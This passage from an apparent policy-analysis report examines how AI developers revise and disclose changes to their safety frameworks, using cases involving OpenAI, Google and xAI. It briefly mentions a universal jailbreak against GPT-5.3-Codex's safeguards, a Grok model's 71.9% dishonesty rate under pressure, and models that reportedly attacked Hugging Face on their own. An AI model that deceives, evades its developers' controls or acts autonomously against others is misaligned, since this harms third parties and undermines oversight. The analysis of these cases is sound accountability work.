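In the table, an itemised account lists the changes and a narrative account describes them in prose. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals. The last column covers only changes to existing commitments and gives the share that weakened, removed or relocated them.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient | Weakening share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
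| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 56% (45–66) | 15% (9–25) | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 67% (57–76) | 31% (23–42) | 93% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 57% (42–71) | 24% (13–39) | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 75% (58–87) | 41% (26–58) | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 48% (31–66) | 11% (4–28) | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 67% (56–76) | 42% (32–53) | 46% |
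| Microsoft 2025 to 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 86% (65–95) | 62% (41–79) | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 71% (51–85) | 25% (12–45) | 73% |
| xAI, two drafts, February 2025 | None | 1 | – | – | 100% |
| xAI February to August 2025 | None | 34 | – | – | 63% |
| xAI August to December 2025 | None | 9 | – | – | 25% |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | None | 44 | – | – | 71% |

Most of the intervals overlap, so the table doesn't support a ranking of developers by candour. Naver's row is the least reliable because the only public English version of its 2024 framework is a summary page, so some of what looks new in 2026 may already have been in the full 2024 text.

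Long accounts weren't noticeably better than short ones. Anthropic used more than 14,000 words to explain version 3.0 and left 67% of the changes unidentified, while Google DeepMind used 358 words for version 3.1 and left 48% unidentified. Lists left 61% unidentified and prose left 70%, but a gap at least that large appears in 13% of the possible ways of assigning the "list" and "prose" labels to the eight pairs, so the difference may well be due to chance.

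Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items in an account. Developers that listed more items tended to leave less out (the rank correlation with the strict rate is −0.58). This is weak evidence, because with only eight pairs a correlation of that size could easily be luck, and it shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes they had to cover.

Requiring developers by law to explain revisions hasn't visibly helped either. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification within thirty days of materially modifying a framework. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect. Zhu argues that developers should have to list each change instead of publishing a justification.

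### No account, and a full redline

xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. They contain 88 material changes, of which 43 weakened an existing commitment, 23 strengthened one and 22 were additions. xAI nevertheless has no silent revision rate, because there is nothing to compare the changes with. Anyone who quotes the 64% should know that it leaves out the developer that explained least. If all 88 changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be 71% and the lenient rate 43%.

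By contrast, Anthropic's redlines show every edit, so Zhu gives a redlined revision a rate of zero by definition. Zhu tested this on the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1, where the redline marks all five material changes (four weakenings and one addition). Without the redline, a reader of Anthropic's changelog and version history would have missed two of the five on the strict reading. One concerned how Anthropic uses internal feedback on its risk reports, and the other concerned which internal models need such a report.

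The zero is partly circular, as Zhu concedes, because the strict test requires an account to convey the direction of a change, and the redline doesn't do that for those two. The redline does show readers where to look, which most changelogs don't.

An earlier dispute about Anthropic also concerned the difference between a summary and a redline. In 2023 the company committed to define ASL-4, the fourth of its graded sets of safeguards, by the time it had a model that needed the third. It reached the third in May 2025 without a public definition of the fourth. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the main version history did not explicitly mention that Anthropic had removed the commitment, although a linked redline covered it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work.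 Whether Anthropic disclosed the change depends on whether readers are expected to open the redline.

### Weakenings and strengthenings

Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%, interval 70% to 80%) weakened, removed or relocated them. No single developer accounts for the result, since the share stays between 67% and 78% when any one of them is left out. Counting mixed changes as weakenings raises the share slightly, and without those changes it is 70%.

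The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 framework. When these are included, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. Neither figure shows whether the frameworks became safer overall, because a promise to hold a meeting counts the same as a promise to halt training.

Zhu's most pointed finding is that developers disclose weakenings less often than strengthenings. On the strict reading, 130 of 187 weakenings were silent (70%), against 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Under a test that treats the changes as independent, a gap that large would arise about 2% of the time if direction made no difference. But changes within one revision aren't independent, which is why Zhu declined to rely on the same test when comparing lists with prose. Counting whole revisions is safer. In seven of the eight, a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings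 was silent, and eight coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, about 7% of the time. Some of the seven also rest on very few cases, such as OpenAI's two strengthenings.

On the lenient reading, the notes omitted 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so the asymmetry nearly disappears. Developers were about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but they were less likely to state the direction of a weakening. A typical entry is "We adjusted the review timetable." A reader who treats every such vague entry as a possible weakening and checks the policy text would avoid most of the effect.

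### The chance that an unmentioned commitment has changed

The silent revision rate starts from changes that are known to have happened. Someone checking a continuity claim usually starts from the other end, with one particular commitment that the account doesn't identify as changed, and wants to know how likely it is to have changed anyway. Zhu doesn't report that figure, but it can be calculated from the paper's counts for the eight pairs with an account:

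Commitments in the earlier versions: 361

Changed: 187 weakened + 54 strengthened = 241

Unchanged: 361 − 241 = 120

Changed, but not identified in the account: 130 + 28 = 158

All commitments not identified as changed: 158 + 120 = 278

Chance that such a commitment had changed: 158 ÷ 278 ≈ 57%

(Another table in the paper implies 240 changed commitments instead of 241, but the result is still 57%.) The chance that it had become weaker is 130 ÷ 278, or about 47%. If a vague mention counts as identifying a change, 77 of the 197 remaining commitments, or 39%, had changed.

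These figures are high mainly because the developers changed 67% of the 361 commitments. When the account doesn't identify a change to a commitment, a reader should lower the chance that it changed by only about ten percentage points from that rate, because the omission is weak evidence that the commitment stayed the same.

Developers also vary widely around the 57%. The same calculation gives 26% for Google DeepMind's version 3.1, 29% for Microsoft and 32% for Meta, then jumps to 63% for Anthropic's version 2.0, 69% for OpenAI, 70% for Google DeepMind's version 3.0, 84% for Anthropic's version 3.0 and 87% for Naver. Microsoft has the worst silent revision rate but one of the lowest chances of a hidden change, because it left 27 of its 40 commitments unchanged. Anthropic explained version 3.0 at great length but kept only nine of 69 commitments as they were. The chance of a hidden change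 depends more on how thoroughly a developer rewrote the document than on how candidly it described the rewrite, and a quick side-by-side look at the two versions is often enough to judge how thorough the rewrite was.

All of this applies only when the developer has revised the document. The eight revisions also include a disproportionate number of large ones. Anthropic changed only four of 60 existing commitments between versions 3.0 and 3.1, so applying the 57% to a small update like that would greatly overstate the risk.

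Zhu's 57% figure measures omissions, not how often developers are wrong when they say their policy is unchanged. A changelog that leaves out an edit isn't false, and Zhu didn't collect and check explicit statements such as "our testing commitments have not changed." Such statements may well be more reliable, since someone presumably had to think about the commitment before vouching for it, but the study contains no evidence either way.

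### How far to trust the codes

A Claude model helped Zhu with the first pass of coding, and other runs and models of the Claude family did all the repeat coding. The two models that agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material did much worse on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. They scored 0.59 and 0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or partly announced, and the strict rate and the asymmetry depend on that distinction. The effect on the strict rate looks small, since on the sample of fifty commitments the two models' codes gave 52% and 55%, compared with 58% from Zhu's.

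The lenient rate has been less stable than the strict rate. It stood at 53% until three fresh runs of the coding showed how sparingly Zhu had been using "partly announced". Re-examining the disputed rows lowered it to 30%, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. Zhu deserves credit for making corrections that went against the paper's thesis and for including the earlier numbers in the appendix. Still, a rate that fell 23 points when the coder reread the evidence needs a wider margin than the printed 26 to 35.

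Zhu also wrote the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disputes. Zhu added the partial code after the first pass, having already seen how the changes were classified. Stelling and colleagues' outside reading of two of the revisions is only a partial check, because Zhu used some of its examples to calibrate the coding.

Claude coded changes made by Anthropic, its developer, which could bias the results. Anthropic's two revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes. Without them, the strict rate is 66% and the lenient rate is 35%, so the overall result doesn't depend on how the models coded Anthropic's changes.

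A larger gap is that nobody has produced the same figure for another industry. Banks, hospitals and social networks also revise their policies, and they may leave out just as much. The 64% figure is a reason not to rely on developers' change notes, but without that comparison it doesn't show that AI developers are unusually secretive.

### Structural secrecy or decoupling

Changes can go unmentioned without anyone deciding to hide them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for cases where the way an organisation divides its work and passes on information keeps people from seeing a problem. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) revisits her study of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after rubber seals in a booster failed. Investigators suspected managers of suppressing what they knew, but Vaughan concluded that the trouble was "structural secrecy,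 not individual secrecy", because everyone involved knew that the seals had been damaged on earlier flights. Engineers began each review with thick packages of charts and day-long arguments. By the top-level review, these had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes that left out the contradictory data.

A changelog condenses a revision in a similar way. Its writers know what they meant the revision to achieve, so they describe it by theme and leave out the individual commitments that changed under each one. This explanation fits the 134 partly announced changes very well. Zhu argues that it doesn't fit the asymmetry, because condensing a document should lose good and bad news alike.

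Zhu suggests that the asymmetry may reflect decoupling, a gap between the formal policy an organisation shows outsiders and what it does. Such an organisation would be expected to describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu doesn't infer intent, and allows that changelog writers may simply be advocates of the new features.

The case for decoupling is weaker than the case for structural secrecy. It depends on an asymmetry that relies on the least reliable code and disappears on the lenient reading. The term also fits loosely, because Zhu compared policies with descriptions of policies and has no data on what the developers did. On the strict reading, developers also failed to identify 94 of 151 new commitments (62%), which would be odd if they were trying to look responsible.

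The pattern by subject also suggests that developers omit changes because they are summarising, not because they are hiding them, though Zhu draws no conclusion from it and some of the numbers are small. The strict rate was lowest for changes to which risks a developer tests for (46%) and to what follows from a bad result (53%). It was highest for governance (78%) and testing methods (72%). Changes to the conditions for halting a release were among those that developers identified most often, although a company trying to play down its retreats would have the most reason to be vague about them. Omissions were most common in the procedural detail, which a busy author would be most likely to summarise.

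## Whether the same words are still applied the same way

When a developer changes only how it applies its policy, the evidence has to come from what it publishes about each new model, chiefly the system card, because there is no new version of the policy and there are no change notes.

### How practice changes under a fixed text

| What the developer does | Public evidence that would reveal it |
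|---|---|
| Reads a clause in a new way | A system card or press statement explaining what the clause "means", set beside earlier cards in which the developer applied it |
| Decides that a program falls outside the policy | A launch without a system card, or a card without the assessments that similar launches received |
| Relies on evaluations of an earlier model | Results that carry an older model's name or date |
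| Makes an exception | A published result on the wrong side of a published limit |
| Gives the work fewer people or less time | Fewer tests or tester-hours from one card to the next, or accounts from staff and outside evaluators |

Decisions about scope are the hardest to see. OpenAI's framework covers any deployment that might plausibly reach a threshold if no existing safeguards report addresses the risks at that threshold. This includes agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially extend what AI can do. The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but OpenAI doesn't commit to publishing the group's decisions, so an outsider may see only that a launch came without a card.

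Reusing old evaluations is often reasonable, and a developer can be open about it. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it reported 3,526 hours of attempts by hired testers to defeat a new safety monitor. The testers had worked with earlier models. OpenAI disclosed this and said a newer model could change some results but "likely not significantly". That may have been right, but old tests do become outdated. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model built for long-running tasks. The company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and it paused access to the model.

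Cuts in testing time are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Both accounts can be true, since automation can run the same tests in far less time. The tests' coverage is better evidence than their duration. For GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges in a public hacking benchmark and blamed infrastructure problems for the other six. One such gap means little, but similar gaps across several cards would suggest that testing was becoming less thorough. Cards rarely include staff numbers, which is partly why the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team was so hard to settle.

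### From clause to evidence

The check starts with the version of the framework in force on launch day. The reader lists every clause that the new program should trigger and rewrites each as a condition and a duty, such as "if a model is High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before outside release". Evidence that the condition is met should come from the developer's own statements, such as its capability rating or its description of who can use the model, because the developer can't easily dispute those. Requirements are also scattered across a framework, so a duty in a table may depend on an appendix that lists acceptable ways to meet it.

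Next, the reader looks for the system card's entry on each clause and marks the clause in one of four ways. A clause is *met* if the developer describes what it did and what resulted (a bare assurance that it followed its framework isn't enough). It is *not met* if the developer's own account shows that it did less than the clause requires. It is *argued not to apply* if the developer gives a reason why the clause's condition doesn't hold, and *not reported* if the card has no entry. If a clause is not reported, the reader then asks the developer about it, because the developer may have done the work without publishing it.

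Applied to five of the clauses that GPT-5.3-Codex triggered, the procedure gives these marks:

| Duty in OpenAI's framework | Entry in the system card | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse before outside release | Refusal training, live monitoring, account enforcement and identity checks, which the Safety Advisory Group judged sufficient | Met |
| Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | A note that these are necessary only with long-range autonomy | Argued not to apply |
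| Regular validation of security controls by outside auditors | A security section that doesn't mention audits | Not reported |
| Contributions to cyberdefence | Free access to a security tool for selected open-source projects | Met |
| Publication of test results and reasons for release | Results for all three tracked areas, with reasoning | Met |

"Met" doesn't mean the safeguards work. The UK's AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex and found a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats them across many requests. OpenAI itself reported that the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of forbidden hacking requests, with up to 200 tries at each.

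### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the second row. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026) announced the company's first launch of a model that it was treating as High in cybersecurity. The framework's table of tracked capabilities has separate columns for thresholds, risks and safeguards. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) wherever OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale. That column doesn't mention autonomy, but according to the risk column, a model skilled at hacking could evade OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

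Near the end of the card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex did. The two readings are:

As written: High cybersecurity + large-scale internal use → safeguards

As OpenAI reads it: High cybersecurity + large-scale internal use + long-range autonomy → safeguards

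The two readings differ less than they seem to, because an appendix lets OpenAI satisfy the duty by showing, through autonomy evaluations, that the model can't act alone. If OpenAI shows this, neither reading requires anything more. The readings differ when nobody knows how autonomous the model is. The text as written then requires OpenAI to supply some other protection, while OpenAI's own reading requires nothing until there is evidence of autonomy.

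OpenAI was in roughly that position. It admitted in the card that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies. It also admitted that its internal monitoring wouldn't have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use, because it reviewed activity only afterwards.

The evidence about the model's autonomy was mixed. OpenAI's simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre found that the model was still making progress after tens of hours of work. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the proxy tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s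 new AI safety law*).

OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same card. It treated the model as High in hacking because it couldn't rule out that level of skill, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had applied the first standard to both, it would probably have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

OpenAI's account of what it intended has some merit, because the words "in conjunction with" appear in the same row of the table and long-range autonomy is what would make a misaligned hacking model so dangerous. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI already lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model with long-range autonomy is High in any tracked area. If the cybersecurity safeguards also depended on autonomy, listing them separately would add little. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, ailabwatch had described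 cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote after the launch that the documents did not look ambiguous.

The text therefore supports The Midas Project's main allegation. OpenAI rated the model High and released it without the safeguards that the clause, as written, requires. Gallagher, writing for the group, is less exact in saying that OpenAI acknowledged its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. OpenAI conceded only that readers might think the framework required the safeguards. Gallagher doesn't mention the remark about inadequate monitoring, which is a more damaging admission.

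The Midas Project also alleged that OpenAI had breached SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks or face fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the lack of a public case doesn't show that the state cleared the company. Nolan wrote about the dispute again on 25 July and reported no finding or penalty.

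The models that attacked Hugging Face that month had reportedly worked on their own for days, so OpenAI's narrower reading no longer helped it much. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, argued that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI promised a technical report after a review. The company can't give the same reason for leaving out the safeguards on these newer models, though the attack doesn't prove that it misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, an older one.

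### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the older evaluations

Deep Think is a specialised reasoning mode for Google's Gemini models. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update, which it called "a major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, the organisation behind the test verified the results.

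In its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's existing evaluations applied. Asked again, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch.

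A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card (Google's name for a system card). Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, users had a new frontier model for seven days while Google pointed to its predecessor's evaluation. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

The score comparison overstates the effect of the update, because Deep Think spends more computation on each problem than the ordinary model does. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would have been fairer. Still, Google would find it hard to argue that "a major upgrade" brought no material increase in performance.

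The clause, as quoted, depends on what an update adds, so whether the underlying model is the same matters less than the dispute suggests. A better reasoning mode can add a great deal to the same model, so Google's first answer doesn't meet the clause even if it was accurate. The additional evaluations could meet it, since the quoted wording is a promise of testing and doesn't mention publication. But Google named no tests, dates or results in its reply, so the right mark is *not reported*.

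Gallagher mentions no correction from Google or action by a regulator. Google could settle most of the matter by saying which model the update ran on, which risks the additional evaluations covered, and whether those evaluations were finished before 12 February.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

The xAI case needs the least interpretation because the company published both the limit and the result that exceeded it. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a condition for deploying a model. The MASK benchmark compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

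xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days later, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI didn't mention the limit, and wrote that the model was for coding, that the company didn't expect it to be widely used as a general-purpose assistant, and that the result therefore did "not currently pose serious concerns".

The limit has no exception for coding models. xAI implied one, but its own reasons for testing weaken the case for it. It ran the MASK test because customers could use the model for general chat, then discounted the result because it expected few of them to do so. It also ran the test without the software that lets the model act as a coding agent, so it could fairly say that the 71.9% result doesn't describe the model's honesty in its intended use, but it gave no figure that does. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater risk with agents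 than with chatbots.

xAI had one better defence available. Elsewhere in the framework it allowed that, for a particular type of release, the benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Gallagher's summary, that a model over the limit cannot be deployed, leaves this out. But xAI didn't invoke the provision in the card or weigh any benefits against the result. Its example of such a release was a hacking model for trusted parties, while Grok Code Fast 1 went to users of partner products and to business customers. The clause should be marked *not met*, with a note that an exception might have been open to xAI.

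In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, pointed out the breach. The Information then reported it, quoting his complaint that xAI was breaking its policy and "trying to do so quietly". The breach is clear, but the evidence doesn't fully support the charge of secrecy, since xAI published the figure in its own model card. Stein-Perlman also thinks that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If so, exceeding the limit may have added little danger, but xAI still released a model within a week of setting a condition that the model failed.

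SB 53 took effect the following January, so California could not have enforced the framework under that law when the model was released. When xAI (2025) revised the framework on 30 December, it kept the limit word for word and added no exception for coding models. Someone comparing the two versions would have concluded that the limit on dishonesty had not changed, although xAI had released a model well above it in between.

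Gallagher reports that a later release, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit with "an honesty rate of 49%". This must mean dishonesty, since 49% honesty wouldn't show that a model was under the limit. By April 2026, xAI was using "a modified version" of the MASK questions (*Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026). The modification may have improved the test, but a score on different questions isn't directly comparable with a limit set for the originals. An outsider would need both models' scores on both sets to know whether the standard had changed. That June, xAI (2026) dropped the numerical limit from its framework.

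### When a clarification amends the policy

Developers have to interpret their policies because nobody can foresee every model. Some clauses are also unclear. One route to OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity requires a model to develop exploits "of all severity levels". Even Johnston, who thought the Hugging Face attack met the Critical threshold, conceded that the flaws involved might not satisfy that wording. OpenAI would be making an ordinary clarification if it published an explanation of what "all" covers, with examples, before the next model came near the threshold.

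A clarification amends a policy when it changes what the developer must do in a case the existing words already covered. Reviewers can test for this by giving the old text to people who haven't heard the explanation and asking them what it requires. If most of them name a duty that the explanation removes, the developer has changed the policy, because outsiders can rely only on the written text. This is true even if the developer is sincerely reporting what the policy's authors meant.

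The timing of an explanation also matters. OpenAI published its reading of the cybersecurity clause on the day it released the first model to which the clause applied, and that reading exempted it from a duty it wasn't ready to meet. The company had already said in the November 2025 system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* that it expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". In December, Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that OpenAI was already planning on that assumption. OpenAI may well have noticed the ambiguity only later, but it had good reason to reread the clause that autumn.

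A developer can start applying the same words differently without acting in bad faith. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the alternative was a costly slowdown. He didn't believe that this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But anyone deciding whether a clause applies faces the same pressure, which is a reason to give more weight to interpretations that a developer published before it needed them.

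Developers can also come to read their policies more strictly. OpenAI's framework refers to determining that a model has crossed a threshold, but the company applied the High safeguards against misuse to GPT-5.3-Codex when it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. This also went beyond the text, but it was more cautious and somewhat to OpenAI's disadvantage. A fair record includes it alongside the narrower reading of the misalignment clause.

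A developer that wants to change a duty can use its own amendment procedure. At OpenAI, changes to the framework go through the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership, as release decisions do. OpenAI didn't say in the card whether its interpretation had gone through them too. It promised to make the meaning explicit in a future version of the framework, but version 2 was still in force six months later. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing its interpretation in the card, though someone who checked only the framework and its change log would have missed it.

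Outsiders can record every published interpretation in their list of versions as if it were a revision, with its date, the clause it affects and the model that prompted it. For OpenAI's framework, this adds an entry for a weakened commitment on 5 February 2026, between two dates on which the text was the same.

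## Building a fair record of past promises

Earlier promises help an outsider judge a new assurance by showing whether the developer does what it said it would do and whether it tells people when it stops. When the developer claims that its safety policy is unchanged, its candour matters more than its reliability. A company that always announces when it drops a promise is unlikely to make that claim falsely, even if it drops promises often, while one that drops them rarely but silently might well do so.

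### What each entry needs

An entry in the record gives the date of the promise, its exact wording, the document it appeared in, any deadline, the outcome, and how the public learned of the outcome. The document matters because a usage policy, a safety framework and a blog post carry different weight. The outcome is one of these:

- **Kept.** The developer did what it promised, by the deadline if there was one.
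- **Missed deadline.** The date passed, but the developer still stands by the promise.
- **Open reversal.** The developer withdrew the promise and told the public.
- **Silent reversal.** The developer withdrew it, and its own account of the revision doesn't identify the withdrawal.
- **Unresolved.** The evidence is in dispute, or nobody outside can see enough to tell.
- **Not yet due.** The deadline or triggering event hasn't arrived.

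A record compiled from news stories will consist almost entirely of failures, because companies rarely make the news for keeping their promises. To avoid this, the compiler should choose the documents first, log every promise in them, and only then look up what happened.

Missed deadlines need their own category because they can be trivial. In October 2024, Anthropic published a list of times it had fallen short of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One round of evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In the same update, Anthropic extended the limit to six months to avoid rushed work. The record should list the self-reported three-day delay and the openly announced weakening separately, because the single entry "Anthropic broke its testing commitment" would be accurate but misleading.

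### Sixteen companies and the White House

The largest attempt at such a record covers the voluntary commitments that the White House secured from fifteen AI companies in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used the wording of the eight commitments to write 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, giving a point only where the company itself had published sufficient evidence by the end of 2024, and the whole team then settled disagreements.

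The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company scored above 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
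| Testing by people who try to make the model misbehave | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |

The paper is inconsistent about Palantir, a data-analysis company. The text lists it among eleven companies with no points for weight security, but the tables give it full marks. The average score for weight security is 17% with no points for Palantir and 23% with full marks, and it is the lowest of any area in both cases.

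The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of the combinations. They would have agreed on about half if each had given points at random to 53% of the combinations, so 76% is only about 0.5 on the chance-corrected scale used to check Zhu's coding. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments. For example, it's hard to say what would count as failing to "protect children".

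### Why published evidence is an imperfect measure

A zero in the study means that the researchers found no adequate published proof. The company may still have done the work, since only the commitment on public reporting obliged it to publish anything. Weight security is an especially awkward case, because a company that described its defences in full would help the people trying to get past them. (Some companies did score points there, so a degree of openness is evidently possible.)

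Published evidence can also make a company's record look better than it is. Fourteen companies got full credit for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they made no models that generate them. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because of a partnership with child-safety organisations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

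The study also excluded journalism and leaks, so that companies would control their own scores. This rule treats every company alike, but it favours those that document themselves well. OpenAI scored highest for a period in which reporters had found that it was giving a safety team too little computing power. It did not earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams, but the press reports could not have lowered its score.

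A record of past promises can use journalism if it labels those sources as journalism. It should mark a promise as unresolved rather than broken when the only finding is that the developer published nothing.

### Six entries

| Promise | What happened | Outcome | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses, in force until January 2024 | OpenAI deleted the words | Silent reversal | Press report, then confirmation |
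| OpenAI, July 2023: 20% of computing power for superalignment, over four years | The team reportedly never came close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 | Unresolved, with strong signs of failure | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, July 2023: the White House commitments | Anthropic took them off its website in early 2025 but said it still stood by them | Promise still in force | An outside monitor |
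| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Google dropped the exclusion in February 2025 | Reversal, partly announced | New principles, compared with archived ones |
| Anthropic, September 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the commitment in February 2026 | Open reversal | Anthropic's announcement |
| Anthropic, February 2026: automated attacks on its own safeguards by January 2027 | Anthropic reported success in October 2026 | Kept early | Anthropic's update log |

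Most of these cases are included because they made news, so they are not a fair basis for ranking the three companies. They do show that summarizing an outcome in one word can leave out a lot.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, including weapons development and "military and warfare". The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported two days later that OpenAI had removed the military wording. OpenAI still told users not to harm themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons.

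OpenAI first said it had rewritten the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable". A spokesperson declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. In a later email, the same spokesperson said the company wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

OpenAI then described the old rule in two incompatible ways. In a statement in Army Technology, it said it had not been clear whether the old policy allowed such beneficial uses. But Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said the company had had "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" use, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego. If Makanju was right, OpenAI had reversed its policy rather than clarified it. The old wording supports her account, since few people would read a ban on "military and warfare" as allowing work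 with the Pentagon.

OpenAI stressed the restrictions that remained, telling CNBC that its policy still didn't allow people to use its tools to harm others or develop weapons. This was accurate, and OpenAI did not claim that nothing had changed, but a customer could easily have concluded that the rewrite was mostly cosmetic. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the narrower wording might let OpenAI support military infrastructure as long as it stayed out of weapons development.

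OpenAI's military work then grew. In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) listed a $200 million agreement for prototypes in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". In its own announcement, OpenAI (2025) gave health care for service members, data on purchasing and cyber defence as examples, and said that all uses had to comply with its usage policies, but didn't mention warfighting. The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who read only OpenAI's post would have pictured a more administrative project.

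OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced a further agreement on 28 February, this one for classified systems. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI listed three red lines, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract language it published prohibits this only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that other safeguards cover the remaining cases, because its models run only in the cloud, where it keeps control of the safety systems, and a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself.

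On 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment that explicitly bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The record should note that the amendment strengthened protections and that OpenAI disclosed it promptly.

In a reply published by Amnesty International that June, OpenAI (2026) described restrictions on how customers use its services as part of its "long-standing approach". The record shows that OpenAI has had such restrictions for years but has changed them considerably. Until January 2024, they ruled out military use altogether.

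### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

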